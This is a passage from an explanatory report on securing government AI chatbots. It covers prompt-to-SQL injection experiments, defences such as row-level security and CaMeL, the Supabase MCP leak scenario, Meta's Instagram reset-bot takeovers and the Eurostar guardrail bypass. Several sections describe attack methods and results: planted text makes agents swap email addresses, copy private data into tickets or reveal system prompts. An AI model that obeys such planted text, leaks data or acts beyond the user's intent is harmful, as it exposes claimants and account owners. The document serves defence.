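| Change another user's record | None | 100% | 100% |
| Read out every user's details | None | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a table | Only read data | 100% | 100% |
| Read another user's details | Show only the signed-in user's data | 100% | 100% |
| Planted text falsifies an answer | Restricted | 100% | 60% |
| Planted text changes a user's email address | Restricted | Not possible | 100% |

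When the prompt had no rule against changing data, an attacker could get the chatbot to change data just by asking. After the researchers added such a rule, a simple request to ignore it failed, but a longer message that imitated the framework's own format worked every time.

The privacy rule stated the signed-in user's ID number and prohibited the model from returning anyone else's data. When a user asked for someone else's email address, the model wrote a query for a record that belonged to both people, and the database found nothing. The rule failed when the attacker claimed to be the other person. The website's software had identified the signed-in user, but it passed that identity to the model as text, which the attacker could contradict with more text.

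For the indirect attacks, the researchers planted text in a job advert's description. One version made the chatbot tell other users that there were no jobs. With another, when an innocent user asked about job descriptions, the agent replaced a victim's email address with the attacker's and then answered the question as usual. Someone who controls the email address on an account can often take over the account by resetting its password.

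The model failed to resist this last attack, but the attack couldn't work on the version limited to one query per question. Ordinary software enforced that limit, and the chatbot had already used its query by the time it read the planted text.

The researchers repeated the attacks on six other models, including GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2. Every model that could run the chatbot reliably was vulnerable to most of the attacks. GPT-4 was the hardest to manipulate. The team couldn't reproduce the email attack on it in 2023, but had done so by the time of their 2025 paper.

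These models are old, and current ones should resist injection more often, though Gemini 4 Argon's results show that even the best still fail. The experiments remain useful because they show what happens after a model fails, which depends more on the database account's permissions than on the model.

### Attacks on five existing applications

Because a job site built for an experiment could be unusually vulnerable, Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, tested five open-source applications by other developers. They hired two outside security analysts, who had up to three hours for each application. The team tested four applications with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the fifth with GPT-4 only.

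The analysts succeeded in 22 of the 23 combinations of application, model and attack that were possible in principle. The 23 exclude attacks that the applications' own code prevented. One application rejected any query that would change data, and another ran exactly one query per question. None of the five applications had a prompt rule limiting whose data a user could see, so the analysts had no such rule to bypass.

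The team also trained a small open model to write attacks, using 361 earlier attempts, 75 of which had worked. With up to 40 tries per combination, the model succeeded in 11 of the 23, mostly against GPT-3.5. It was less effective than the analysts, but an attacker could run such a tool against many websites at little cost.

For ethical reasons, Pedro and colleagues ran the applications on their own machines instead of attacking live versions. Their results therefore don't account for any monitoring, restricted accounts or usage limits that a careful operator might add. A later article, *Words Become SQL* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025), says that public reports of customer databases destroyed in this way remain rare, probably in part because organisations disclose little, but it lists three published vulnerabilities in popular frameworks. None of this work measures attacks on a deployed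 government service, so it provides no live figure to compare with GOV.UK Chat's 508 jailbreak attempts.

### What each defence stopped

The 2023 paper tested four defences on a bookshop website: database permissions, query rewriting, preloaded data and a checking model. The 2025 paper replaced database permissions with query checking because the researchers wanted defences they could build into LangChain, and permissions are set in the database. The change was not based on how well permissions worked.

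| Defence | How it works | What it stopped | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database permissions | The chatbot's account can only read | Changes and deletions | Negligible |
| Query checking | Software rejects queries that do more than read | Changes and deletions | 0.7 milliseconds |
| Query rewriting | Software narrows each query to the user's own rows | Reading other people's data | 1.87 milliseconds |
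| Preloaded data | Software puts the user's data in the prompt beforehand | Reading other people's data | 0.7 milliseconds |
| Checking model | A second model inspects query results for planted instructions | Most planted-text attacks | About 0.4 seconds |

Query checking and database permissions stopped the same attacks, but permissions are the safer choice. A checker has to recognise every way of writing a harmful command, whereas the database enforces permissions when it runs the command, however the model wrote it. OSV's *CVE-2025-59333*, an entry in a public list of software flaws, describes a database tool whose "read-only" mode relied on an inadequate check of the query's text.

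Query rewriting protects privacy even when the attacker fully controls what the model writes. Suppose a hijacked model asks for every user's email address while user 5 is signed in. The software replaces the table of users in that query with a smaller one containing only user 5's row, so the database returns only user 5's address. However, developers have to list every sensitive table and the condition for each, and any table they forget is unprotected.

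Preloading works well when a user has only a little data, because the model may not need the database. Longer prompts cost more, however, and a full claims history might not fit in one. In the 2025 version, the model could still query the database if it found the preloaded data insufficient, so a hijacked model might query it anyway. For a firm guarantee, developers would also have to remove the model's access to other people's records.

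The checking model was the only defence that stopped planted text from falsifying an answer. Permissions can't prevent this, because the user is entitled to read the advert that contains the planted text. But the checker's success depended heavily on its instructions. On 60 planted texts, GPT-3.5 caught 55% when it saw only the query results, 88% when it also saw the user's question, and 100% when it had to write down its reasoning first. GPT-4's detection rate fell slightly across the same changes, from 98% to 93%. Rebuff, a general-purpose detector, caught about 80% with either model.

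On a larger set of 1,120 planted texts, the best version caught 99.55%, missing about five. Pedro and colleagues had a model generate many of these texts as variations on the analysts' prompts, and nobody revised the attacks to defeat the checker. The twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked strong until attackers adapted to them.

The checker raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results. This is compatible with a true rate of up to 2%, or 2,000 false alarms in 100,000 lookups, by the method used earlier for the 508 jailbreak attempts. The harmless results were synthetic, so real case notes might cause more false alarms.

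Pedro and colleagues put considerable work into making model-written SQL safer, but their first recommendation to developers is to use parameterised queries or fixed interfaces instead. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of systems that turn questions into SQL, also recommends parameterised queries, along with read-only execution and checks on the model's output. It suggests testing with software that simulates an attacker who tries to extract private data over several turns.

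*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) and *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) study whether models themselves can follow access rules. A model that does this well would be a useful extra check. It still couldn't replace a database rule, because a successful injection could change the model's decision but not the rule.

### The Supabase demonstration

A 2025 demonstration showed how planted text could reach a database account with far too much access. It involved software from Supabase, a company that provides PostgreSQL databases to app developers. The software connects these databases to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for models to use outside tools.

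Willison's *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (2025) describes a scenario from a team at General Analysis. A developer asks an AI coding assistant to list the latest support tickets. A customer has planted instructions in one of them. The assistant follows them, reads private data from elsewhere in the database and copies it into the ticket, where the customer can see it.

Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* describes three parties with different levels of access. The customer could only create tickets and messages. The human support agent could read and answer tickets but couldn't open sensitive tables. The developer's assistant could run any query on any table because it used a key that bypasses every rule about which rows a user may see. In another example of the confused deputy problem, the attacker had the least access of the three but could instruct the assistant, which had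 the most.

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) accepts that connecting an agent to a live database without further safeguards can leak data, but attributes the problem to how language models use tools, not to MCP. The company denies that MCP bypasses the database's row rules, but acknowledges that the software was running with higher privileges in this case. These statements are compatible because the database enforces its row rules but exempts the key the software used.

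Supabase also writes that nobody had reported a customer data leak through MCP. That is mildly reassuring, but such a leak would look much like a developer's normal queries and could easily go unnoticed.

Supabase had already wrapped query results in warnings that told the model not to follow instructions in the results, and had experimented with models that looked for dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but did not remove it. Its current documentation recommends a read-only mode by default, in which Supabase runs the model's SQL through a database account that can't write. This would have stopped the assistant from copying data into the ticket, but the assistant could still have read the data, which might then have leaked by another route.

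Supabase's main advice is "Never connect AI agents directly to production data", meaning the data in a live system. A software developer can usually follow this by working on a copy with invented customers, but a benefits chatbot has to look up real claims. Supabase also recommends that a person approve each tool call, though it warns that people will tire of checking. A developer can at least read the query before approving it, but a parent asking about childcare support can't be expected to do that.

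The closest government equivalent may be an assistant for caseworkers, not a public chatbot. If the assistant summarised claimants' messages and had the caseworker's access to every claim, a claimant could misuse that access by putting instructions in a message. A department could reduce this risk by limiting the assistant to the claim the caseworker has open.

### One claim in a database of two million

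Suppose a department holds one record for each of its two million claimants. A parent signs in and asks, "When is my next payment?" The chatbot needs two facts from one record. Now suppose an attacker has completely hijacked the model and chooses every query and tool call. The table shows what the attacker could reach under four designs, if each is configured correctly.

| Design | Records the model could read | Records it could change | What sets the limit |
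|---|---|---|---|
| Full-access account, free-form SQL | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 | Only the model's own behaviour |
| Read-only account, free-form SQL | 2,000,000 | 0 | Database permissions |
| Restricted view with row-level security, read-only | 1, without the hidden fields | 0 | A database rule tied to the signed-in person |
| Fixed function, claimant number from the login session | 1, and only the fields returned | 0 | Application code |

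With a full-access account, changing records is easier than stealing them. If each chat answer could show 50 records, an attacker would need 40,000 answers to copy all two million claims, and staff might notice. But a single command could replace the bank details on every claim. The job site also used a full-access account.

A read-only account prevents that command from working and takes little effort to set up, but it does nothing to keep data confidential. An attacker looking for one person, such as a former partner who has moved to a secret address, needs only one successful query, and the department can't make the address secret again.

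The third design combines views with row-level security. A view is a saved query that behaves like a table, and it can leave out fields the chatbot doesn't need, such as bank details and caseworkers' notes. Row-level security is a database rule that limits which rows a given user or role may read or change. Together they let the model write any query about the parent's own claim. For instance, it could add up her payments since January even if no developer had planned for that question. If a hijacked model queried everybody's claims, the database would return only hers.

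In the fixed-function design, the model writes no SQL and only calls a function that looks up the next payment. The software takes the claimant number from the login session, as in the childcare lookup in the first section, and returns only the payment's date and amount. A hijacked model would get the same record however many times it called the function.

If developers let the model fill in the number instead, the function exposes all two million records through repeated calls. It would still look restricted in a design document, because each call returns only one record.

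Fixed functions are less flexible because developers need to write one for each kind of question. A parent who asks why her March payment was lower may find that no function covers it. A bug in a function could also expose other people's records if the function uses a full-access account. A department can guard against this by having the function read from a restricted view, so that the database also checks whose record it returns.

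A department may eventually want the chatbot to change records. A function that updated the parent's own bank details would raise the last figure in the table from 0 to 1. The software would have to check that the person asking owns the account, which a login session makes possible. It should also ask the parent to confirm the change on a screen that the model doesn't control, because planted text could otherwise trigger it without her knowledge.

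Fixed functions are the best choice for most questions about a claim, since people tend to ask about the same few things. Free-form SQL through a restricted view is easier to justify when questions vary widely, but its safety depends on several details of how the database applies its rules.

### Where row rules fail

PostgreSQL can restrict access to individual rows and columns, as its manual page *Row Security Policies* explains. This contradicts a 2023 claim by Pedro and colleagues, who used PostgreSQL, that database permissions work only on whole tables and so can't protect individual records. The manual page also lists exceptions that could expose two million records instead of the one in the table above.

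Row security is off by default, so any account with access to a table can read all of its rows. Once it is on, the database shows no rows unless a policy permits them. But developers have to enable it on each table separately, so a table they add later may be open to everyone the chatbot serves.

A table's owner normally bypasses the row rules, as do superusers (accounts with unlimited power over the database) and any role with a special bypass attribute. If a developer creates the claims table and then connects the chatbot through the same account, the row rules will look correct but have no effect. PostgreSQL has a setting that forces owners to obey the rules, but superusers and roles with the bypass attribute remain exempt. The chatbot therefore needs its own account with none of these powers.

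Views can cause a similar problem because, by default, a PostgreSQL view reads the underlying table with the permissions of the view's owner, not those of the person running the query. If the same account owns the view and the table, the database may skip the row rules for everyone who uses the view. Google Cloud's *Parameterized secure views overview* warns that rules on the underlying tables may not apply to views without extra configuration. In the third design, developers must therefore either configure the view to use the caller's permissions or write the view so that it returns only one claimant's rows.

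Several rules on the same table can also expose more than intended, because PostgreSQL by default shows a row if any one of them permits it. Suppose one rule lets claimants see their own records, and a developer later adds another to let helpdesk staff see all open claims. If the developer forgets to limit the new rule to staff, every claimant can see all open claims too. PostgreSQL also offers restrictive rules, which a row must satisfy in addition to the others.

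Row rules don't apply to commands that affect a whole table, such as emptying it, so the chatbot's account must not have permission to run them. The checks that keep data consistent also bypass row rules. For example, if claim numbers must be unique, an attempt to add a record with an existing number will fail, and the error reveals that the claim exists. This method doesn't work from an account that can't add records.

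A more serious mistake concerns how the database identifies the person making a request. In the manual's simplest examples, the row rule compares a name in the row with the name of the current database user. A department with two million claimants would need two million database users to do this, so developers often give the application one shared account. The application then stores the signed-in person's number in a session setting, where the row rule reads it.

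This works when programmers write all the queries. But a user connected to the database can normally change a custom setting of this kind, and so can a model that writes free-form SQL. A hijacked model could replace the parent's number with her neighbour's, and the row rule would then show the neighbour's claim. Read-only access doesn't prevent this, because changing a setting doesn't alter any stored record. Similarly, the privacy rule on the job site failed because the attacker could change the information about who was asking.

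Developers can find many of these mistakes by connecting through the chatbot's account and trying to read another claimant's record. A test from an administrator's account proves little, since administrators can see everything. Developers should also try to change the identity that the row rule relies on, and repeat the whole test whenever they add a table, a view or a rule.

### Parameterised secure views

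Parameterised secure views solve the problem with the session setting by keeping the person's identity out of the model's reach. Google offers them in AlloyDB, its version of PostgreSQL. Each view contains a condition with a blank, such as "show claims where the claimant number equals ___". The application sends the database the model's query and, separately, the number from the login session. The database fills in the blank with that number and runs the query only on the rows that match.

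In Google Cloud's example, airline customer 12345 asks where her bag is. The model may write a query that is too broad, either by mistake or because someone has manipulated it, but the database still returns only her rows. This resembles the query rewriting that Pedro and colleagues tested, except that the database filters the rows itself, so no separate program has to find each table name in the model's SQL.

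One database account can serve every customer because it has access to a parameterized secure view but not to the table underneath. Google Cloud's tutorial *Secure and control access to application data using parameterized secure views* shows the database rejecting a direct request for the table and then returning rows through the view. The database also further restricts queries that use these views, to stop them from escaping the limits or consuming too many resources.

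The application must add the customer number and make the database call itself, and the model should only be able to pass it a query. In the tutorial, the account that runs the query also supplies the customer number. If developers gave the model a direct connection through that account, a hijacked model could supply any number.

Google's pages describe its own product and include no results from attacks on it. The method is still convincing because it works the same way as the parameterised queries that solved SQL injection. Google Cloud has announced the feature for two other databases, Cloud SQL and Spanner. A department that uses a different database can use fixed functions to get similar protection for common questions.

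### What least privilege leaves open

A chatbot that can read only one record can still disclose it to the wrong person. Under any of the four designs, someone who has stolen the parent's password, or a partner who knows it, can ask about her claim. The login is valid, so the database returns her data. Stronger sign-in checks help, and so does leaving out fields the answer doesn't need, such as her address when the question is about a payment date.

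Totals can also reveal individual records. Suppose a chatbot can't show other people's claims but can give local statistics. It reports that five claimants in a village receive £4,100 a month between them, and that the four under 60 receive £3,300. Anyone who knows which claimant is 60 or older can work out that this person receives £800. A rule against totals for fewer than four people would have allowed both answers.

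*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) notes a similar problem in a system that analyses database contents and draws charts. The paper's more secure designs keep planted text away from the model that writes the analysis code, but the analysis and charts can still leak information. A chatbot for claimants can avoid most of this risk by offering no statistics, or only those the department has already published.

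A third party may be able to extract the parent's own data through a link. Suppose a nursery can attach a note to her claim, and the note contains planted instructions. When she asks about her payment, the model reads the note along with her record and writes a link with her personal details hidden in the address. If she clicks it, her browser sends the details to the attacker's server. Some chat windows load images automatically, so an image link would send the details without a click.

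Willison calls the combination behind such attacks the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. A chatbot that answers questions about claims needs private data, but the department can remove the other two. A fixed function can leave out free-text notes, and ordinary software can block links and images whose addresses aren't on an approved list. If an agent has to read untrusted text, developers can track that text through the system and restrict what it may influence.

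*Reimagining Text-to-SQL* recommends logging what the model does, and staff need these logs to investigate an attack. But a log that includes query results gradually accumulates copies of the claims that the row rules protect, and many more people may have access to it. A department could log the query, the time and the claimant's number, and leave out the contents of the claimant's record. Any copies it keeps need the same restrictions as the original database.

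None of these limits guarantees a correct answer. Google Cloud argues in a paper on AlloyDB that 80% or even 90% accuracy in turning questions into SQL isn't good enough in many industries. At 90%, a service that received 100,000 questions would run 10,000 wrong queries even without an attack. A wrong query can produce a believable result, such as the parent's payment for last year instead of this year, and she may have no way to tell that it's wrong.

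Fixed functions avoid errors of this kind because a programmer has written and tested each query. The model can still misreport the result, especially if planted text contains instructions to do so. The application can reduce this risk by showing the payment date and amount directly from the database, in a separate box above the model's explanation. The parent would then see the right figures even if the explanation was wrong, though a confident statement that the payment had been cancelled might still mislead her.

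## Two failures in commercial support chatbots: Meta and Eurostar

The database experiments ran on test systems, so they can't show what happens when strangers can reach a chatbot with real powers. Meta and Eurostar provide evidence from live services. Meta's support chatbot could start a password reset for people locked out of Instagram, and Eurostar's answered passengers' questions on the train operator's website. Government services also need to restore access to accounts, check who is asking and send people messages.

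### What Meta's assistant could do

Meta introduced the assistant in December 2025 to take scam reports, explain why content had disappeared and reset passwords, according to MacRumors' *Meta AI Support Bot Helped Hackers Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026). In March 2026 the company announced that all Facebook and Instagram accounts would get AI support. The product page promised "Solutions, not just suggestions", according to 404 Media's *Hackers simply asked Meta AI to give them access*, the first report of the attacks. Meta had a real problem to solve, because people who lost their accounts had long been unable to get help from a human, according to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026).

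The attack took little skill. In the version The Indian Express (2026) describes from hackers' videos, the attacker gave the chatbot the victim's username and asked it to change the account's email address to one of his own. The chatbot sent a code to the new address and, after the attacker typed it into the chat, offered him a password reset.

The code proved only that the attacker could read his own email. He never had to show any connection to the account, for example by opening a message sent to the address already on file.

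Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, gives a slightly different account. Meta intended the tool to email a reset link to locked-out users. The software should have rejected any request whose email address didn't match the one on the account, but a bug made it send the link anyway. The two accounts differ on whether the chatbot first attached the new address to the account. In both, the software let the person making the request choose where the proof of ownership was sent.

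Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, probably protected accounts from takeover. According to Meta, an attacker who had reset a password could log in only if the owner had not turned on this protection. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* claims that the attack bypassed it. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* supports Meta's version, reporting that hackers could request resets on protected accounts but could not take them over. Meta's version is more likely to be right, since a false statement to a regulator would carry legal risk.

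### How long the flaw was open, and how many accounts it affected

The widely reported figure of about 20,000 accounts comes from a notice that Meta filed with Maine's attorney general. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) gives a total of 20,225 people, 30 of them in Maine. It dates the breach to 17 April 2026 and its discovery to 31 May, 44 days later. Techdirt's *Meta Admits Its ‘AI’ Helped Hackers Compromise 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (2026) describes a three-week hacking spree, which the dates in the filing contradict.

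The figure of 20,225 people notified by Meta may be a maximum, although several reports, including one in This Week in Security, say "at least" 20,225. In its letter to Nebraska, Meta counted users whose passwords someone reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an unauthorised person had probably entered. Meta calls its Nebraska figure of 37 users an upper bound because some of them may have been recovering their own accounts. If Meta counted the same way everywhere, 20,225 is also an upper bound, and it would exclude people whose passwords the attackers reset without getting into their accounts.

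The Maine listing doesn't state whether the total covers the United States or the world. Maine and Nebraska together have about 1% of the US population and 67 of the affected users, so the same rate across the country would give roughly 6,700. The total is three times that, which suggests it includes other countries, although attackers may also have favoured accounts in states with more celebrities.

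The start date is less certain than the listing implies. According to The Decoder, the security blog The CyberSec Guru found the method mentioned on Telegram in late March, three weeks before Meta says the breach began. The end date is also unclear. The Decoder reports an emergency fix on 29 May, two days before Meta says it discovered the flaw. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* says that on 2 June, after Meta had announced a fix, more users reported losing their accounts. Those users may have lost access earlier and only just noticed, or the attackers may have found another route.

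The victims included the cosmetics retailer Sephora, the dormant Obama White House account and the most senior enlisted member of the US Space Force. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that hackers defaced the last two with pro-Iranian images. Other hackers targeted short usernames, which can sell for six-figure sums. Meta told the regulator that it didn't know what personal information the intruders had seen, but private messages, dates of birth and contact details had been accessible.

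On the day it discovered the attacks, Meta switched off the support tool and cancelled the reset links the tool had sent. It locked the affected accounts behind a security check and told their owners to choose new passwords. Meta promised that, before relaunching the tool, it would make the software check the email address against the account's records. It is also reviewing similar recovery processes on its other platforms. None of the measures in the letter involves retraining the model, rewriting its instructions or adding a filter for suspicious messages.

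### Prompt injection or a missing permission check

Many reports, including The Decoder's, called the attack a prompt injection, and so did the experts Reuters consulted. But Meta told the regulator that the tool had "functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in "a separate code path", which implies an ordinary software fault.

The published evidence fits Meta's explanation better, because the reported conversations did not require the chatbot to go against its operator's instructions. Krebs on Security describes the new email address as part of the chatbot's standard reset process. The attackers lied about who they were and asked for a service the chatbot was meant to provide.

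Meta had a reason to prefer this explanation, which clears the AI product of blame, and the company has not published the chatbot's instructions or code. If those instructions required the model to check ownership and attackers got it to skip the check, the attack was a prompt injection after all. The Decoder also repeats a single security blog's claim that a second method was circulating, in which attackers got the assistant to enter a supposed development mode. That would be prompt injection in the strict sense.

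A filter for injections would probably not have helped in either case. A legitimate user who has changed email provider and forgotten her password would send much the same message as the attackers did. The honest and fraudulent requests differ in whether the sender owns the account, which the text of the message doesn't show.

A reset function with no field for an email address would have stopped the attack. The model could pass it a username, and the function would send the link to the address on file. An attacker who had completely hijacked the model could still make it call the function, but the link would go to the account's owner. The same would happen if the attacker had simply lied to a model that followed its instructions perfectly.

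Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift told Reuters that the model had "privileged actions without privileged access controls". This description is accurate whichever explanation is right, and it matches the confused deputy problem. It also fits the fact that two-factor authentication held during the attack on thousands of accounts. That check ran in the login software, where nothing said to the chatbot could affect it.

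### The four weaknesses in Eurostar's chatbot

Eurostar's chatbot could answer general questions but not act on a customer's account. Ross Donald of the security company Pen Test Partners tested it under Eurostar's published scheme for reporting flaws, and his firm released its findings on 22 December 2025. *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) quotes his report at length.

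The most interesting weakness was in the guardrail. When a message passed the content filter, the server gave it a cryptographic signature, a code that lets software detect changes to the text. The customer's browser sent the whole conversation back to the server with each new message, but the server checked only the newest message's signature. Donald could therefore send a harmless new message and rewrite the earlier ones, which went to the model as trusted context without another check.

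The chatbot had three other weaknesses. Once past the guardrail, Donald got the model to reveal its system prompt and the name of the underlying model. He also got it to write HTML, the code that web pages are made of, which his browser ran because the chat window didn't treat the answer as plain text. Finally, the server accepted made-up identifiers for conversations and messages.

| Weakness | Check the server didn't enforce | What Donald showed | What he didn't show |
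|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail bypass | Signatures on earlier messages | Unapproved text reached the model | Any unauthorised action |
| Disclosure of instructions | The same check, which let the injection through | The system prompt and the model's name | Access to customer data |
| Code in answers | Removal of active code before display | Code ran in his own browser | Code running in anyone else's browser |
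| Unverified identifiers | Whether an identifier was genuine and belonged to the user | The server accepted arbitrary values | Access to another person's chat |

Donald thought an attacker might be able to combine the last two weaknesses. If the attacker could attach his text to someone else's conversation, that person's browser might load and run the code. Donald didn't test this, and City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed* quotes Pen Test Partners as saying that it didn't try to reach other users' conversations or data. Eurostar told City AM that the chatbot had no access to other systems and that a login protected customer data.

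In *Eurostar chatbot analysis*, mldangelo, a developer of Promptfoo, a tool for red-teaming language models, argues that most of what Donald reported wasn't a vulnerability. Donald did not demonstrate access to other people's data or any unauthorised action. Bypassing the guardrail of a chatbot that has no tools only changes what it writes to the person who bypassed it. A system prompt isn't necessarily secret either, since Anthropic and xAI publish some of theirs. mldangelo accepts that the chat window should not have run code from the model, but rates that as a minor web bug.

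This is a fair assessment of the harm at the time, and Donald agreed that the larger risk would come once the chatbot handled personal data. But a missing check is easy to overlook when a company later connects the same chatbot to bookings or refunds. The developer also points out that harm could come sooner, if a support agent opened the attacker's chat. This risk matters for public bodies because their staff often review conversations, as GOV.UK Chat's do. If a staff page ran code from stored answers, an attacker's script could run in the browser of someone authorised to read thousands of chats.

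Eurostar's mistake with conversation histories is also common. *When AI Meets the Web* (2025) examined ready-made website chatbots. It found eight, used on 8,000 websites, that accepted the history from the visitor's browser without verifying it. Seven of the eight let an attacker add both fake chatbot replies and messages labelled as the operator's instructions. None alerted the site's owner to the attempts. A department could introduce this flaw simply by buying such a product.

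Either of two simple changes would fix this. The server can keep its own copy of the conversation and accept only the newest message from the browser, or it can verify every signature and check that the messages belong to that conversation and are in the right order. Neither change prevents prompt injection in the newest message, but both ensure that the filter has at least checked everything the user typed.

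### How Eurostar handled the report

Pen Test Partners first emailed Eurostar on 11 June 2025 and followed up a week later but got no reply, according to City AM. After nearly a month, a colleague of Donald's contacted Eurostar's head of security through LinkedIn. Eurostar had meanwhile moved its reporting scheme to an outside provider and could find no record of the original email. Security.NL's *Kwetsbaarheden in AI-chatbot maakten omzeilen van guardrails mogelijk* reports that when the colleague asked for confirmation that the report had arrived, the head of security replied that some people would see this as blackmail.

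Eurostar says it dealt promptly with any problems found in early testing. Willing writes that Pen Test Partners confirmed the repairs before publishing, but also quotes Donald as unsure whether Eurostar had fully fixed every issue. A public body can avoid losing reports when it changes supplier by keeping its old reporting address open and transferring any unresolved reports.

### Chatbots that send email

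*Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes how attackers can abuse a chatbot's ability to email someone a copy of a chat, which seems much less risky than the ability to reset a password. De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the bug bounty company Intigriti, tested customer service chatbots over a few weekends and earned more than $50,000 from companies that pay for reports of security flaws.

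An emailed transcript contains what the user typed and what the model replied, so an attacker can influence most of the email. In one case, the chatbot also accepted messages by email and identified customers by the "From" line, which a sender can forge. De Ceukelaire got it to send another person a phishing message from the company's real support address, so the recipient would have had little reason to suspect it.

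The same weakness becomes much more serious if the chatbot can read bills or edit profiles. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire report that some chatbots treated a forged sender as the account's owner and that, in some instances, the attacker could receive a copy of the reply containing the customer's data. In another example, a chatbot required a one-time code and limited the number of guesses, but the guess counter treated different ways of writing one email address as different addresses, so the attacker got extra attempts.

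They also challenge the idea that human approval makes an agent safe. An attacker can write an email that appears to quote an earlier reply from company staff. If the support software displays the quotation as a genuine message, the agent and its human supervisor may both treat the request as already approved by a colleague. Their example ends with a refund of $4,200. Like the altered history at Eurostar, the forged approval works because the system accepts an outsider's version of what happened earlier. A refund system could instead check for an approval that a named employee had recorded in the system itself.

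The article doesn't name the companies or state how many chatbots De Ceukelaire tested, so it doesn't show how common these flaws are. It also mixes documented cases with illustrations. The payments do show that several companies accepted his reports as genuine. A safer design sends transcripts only to the signed-in user's verified address, or lets the user download them from the chat window.

### Checks in the software that performs the action

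Heaton's commentary on the Intigriti research, *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf* (2026), observes that people can misuse even a chatbot with no injection problem if nobody checks who is asking for an action. Heaton advises organisations to list every action their chatbot can take, as distinct from what it can say. Each action needs a check in the software that carries it out, using information the conversation can't change.

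| Action | What the model may pass on | What the software must find out for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Restore access to an account | The username | An address or device already on record |
| Email a transcript | The request | The signed-in user's verified address |
| Change the bank account on a claim | The new account details | Who has signed in, and whether she may change this claim |
| Continue a conversation | The newest message | The earlier messages, from the server's own copy |

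In the third row, a login session can establish that a parent is who she claims to be, but not that she may redirect the payment. The claim might belong to her former partner, or she might be helping an elderly father who has authorised her only to read his letters. Public services often deal with carers, accountants and legal guardians acting for other people, so the software has to look up what each person may do on each record. Row-level security can enforce part of this inside the database, but it doesn't control where the software sends a reset link.

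If developers put the check in the website's form, a chatbot that calls the same function by another route will skip it. Meta's reference to "a separate code path" suggests something similar happened at Meta. A check inside the function itself applies to the website, the chatbot and the telephone helpdesk. It also helps human staff, because callers were talking them into resetting passwords long before chatbots existed.

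A department can test such a check without using the language model. Testers call the function directly, try to send a reset link for one test account to another account's address, and see whether the function rejects the request. Unlike a filter, a correctly written comparison of two addresses gives the same result however persuasive the attacker is. Testers still have to repeat the test for every function and every way of calling it.

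The hardest case is a person who has lost both her phone and access to her email. No address or device on record can help, so the chatbot can't distinguish her from an impostor. It should be able to pass her to trained staff who can examine other evidence, but not make an exception itself. Automated identity checks may not establish who she is either. The Decoder, citing The CyberSec Guru, reports that some attackers passed Meta's checks by using AI to turn victims' public photographs into selfie videos. Meta's letter doesn't mention this, so the claim is unconfirmed.

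### Differences between these companies and a public service

Meta's failure is relevant to government chatbots that can take actions. GOV.UK Chat can't reset a password or send an email, so it doesn't have this risk today. Eurostar's chatbot is a closer match because it also only answered questions. However, the Government Digital Service already stores conversations in its own database, so its software doesn't need to trust a history sent from the user's phone.

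Neither case shows how often public services make these mistakes. The failures became known because criminals boasted about one and a security company published details of the other, and services that get less attention may be better or worse.

When someone asks to recover an account, some public bodies can verify them more easily than Instagram, which doesn't normally know who its users are. A tax or benefits office may hold documents and records of past dealings that staff can check a person's story against. But the consequences of an error can be harder to reverse. Jane Wong, a security researcher whose Instagram accounts the hackers took, told Reuters that she got them reinstated in 5 to 10 minutes. A claimant whose payment has gone to a thief might wait weeks for the money, and if a violent former partner learns a claimant's address, the disclosure can't be undone.

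Meta could also stop the attack by turning off the whole tool, with little effect on anyone except locked-out users. A benefits office that had replaced its telephone line with a chatbot would have to choose between leaving a known flaw open and cutting claimants off. The office needs another way for claimants to reach it before it gives the chatbot any power over their accounts.

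## CaMeL and related designs: keeping untrusted text from directing actions

Booking software can check that a signed-in parent is allowed to cancel an appointment, but not that she wants to. If her agent follows instructions planted in a letter and cancels the appointment, the request comes from her account and passes the check. An agent that reads other people's text and takes actions therefore needs a safeguard to keep that text from determining those actions.

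*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Google DeepMind, 2025) introduced CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which uses software around the model to keep untrusted text from directing actions. The software limits what a manipulated model can do, so the design does not rely on the model to resist planted text.

### How CaMeL handles a letter

Suppose the parent uploads a letter and types, "Book the appointment requested in this letter." CaMeL divides the work between two language models and an interpreter, ordinary software that carries out a program step by step (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026).

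The first model is the planner. It receives the parent's request and descriptions of the available tools, but never the letter. It then writes a program in a restricted form of Python, a common programming language. In simplified form, the program might be:

```
letter = read_upload()
kind   = reader("Which type of appointment?", letter, answer=APPOINTMENT_TYPES)
latest = reader("What is the deadline?", letter, answer=DATE)
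slots  = find_slots(kind, before=latest)
slot   = ask_parent_to_choose(kind, slots)
book(kind, slot)
```

The interpreter runs the first line and stores the letter's text as `letter`. For the next two lines, it calls the second model, the reader, which receives the letter and a question. The reader has no tools and must answer in a set form, here a date and a type of appointment chosen from a list. The interpreter stores both answers without showing them to the planner. Planted instructions that take over the reader can therefore change the deadline, but they can't add a line to the program.

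Separating the two models isn't enough if the program passes the reader's answers to a powerful tool. Suppose another program emailed the parent's claim details to the address given in the letter. An attacker would only have to put his own address in the letter to receive them, and the program would still run as planned.

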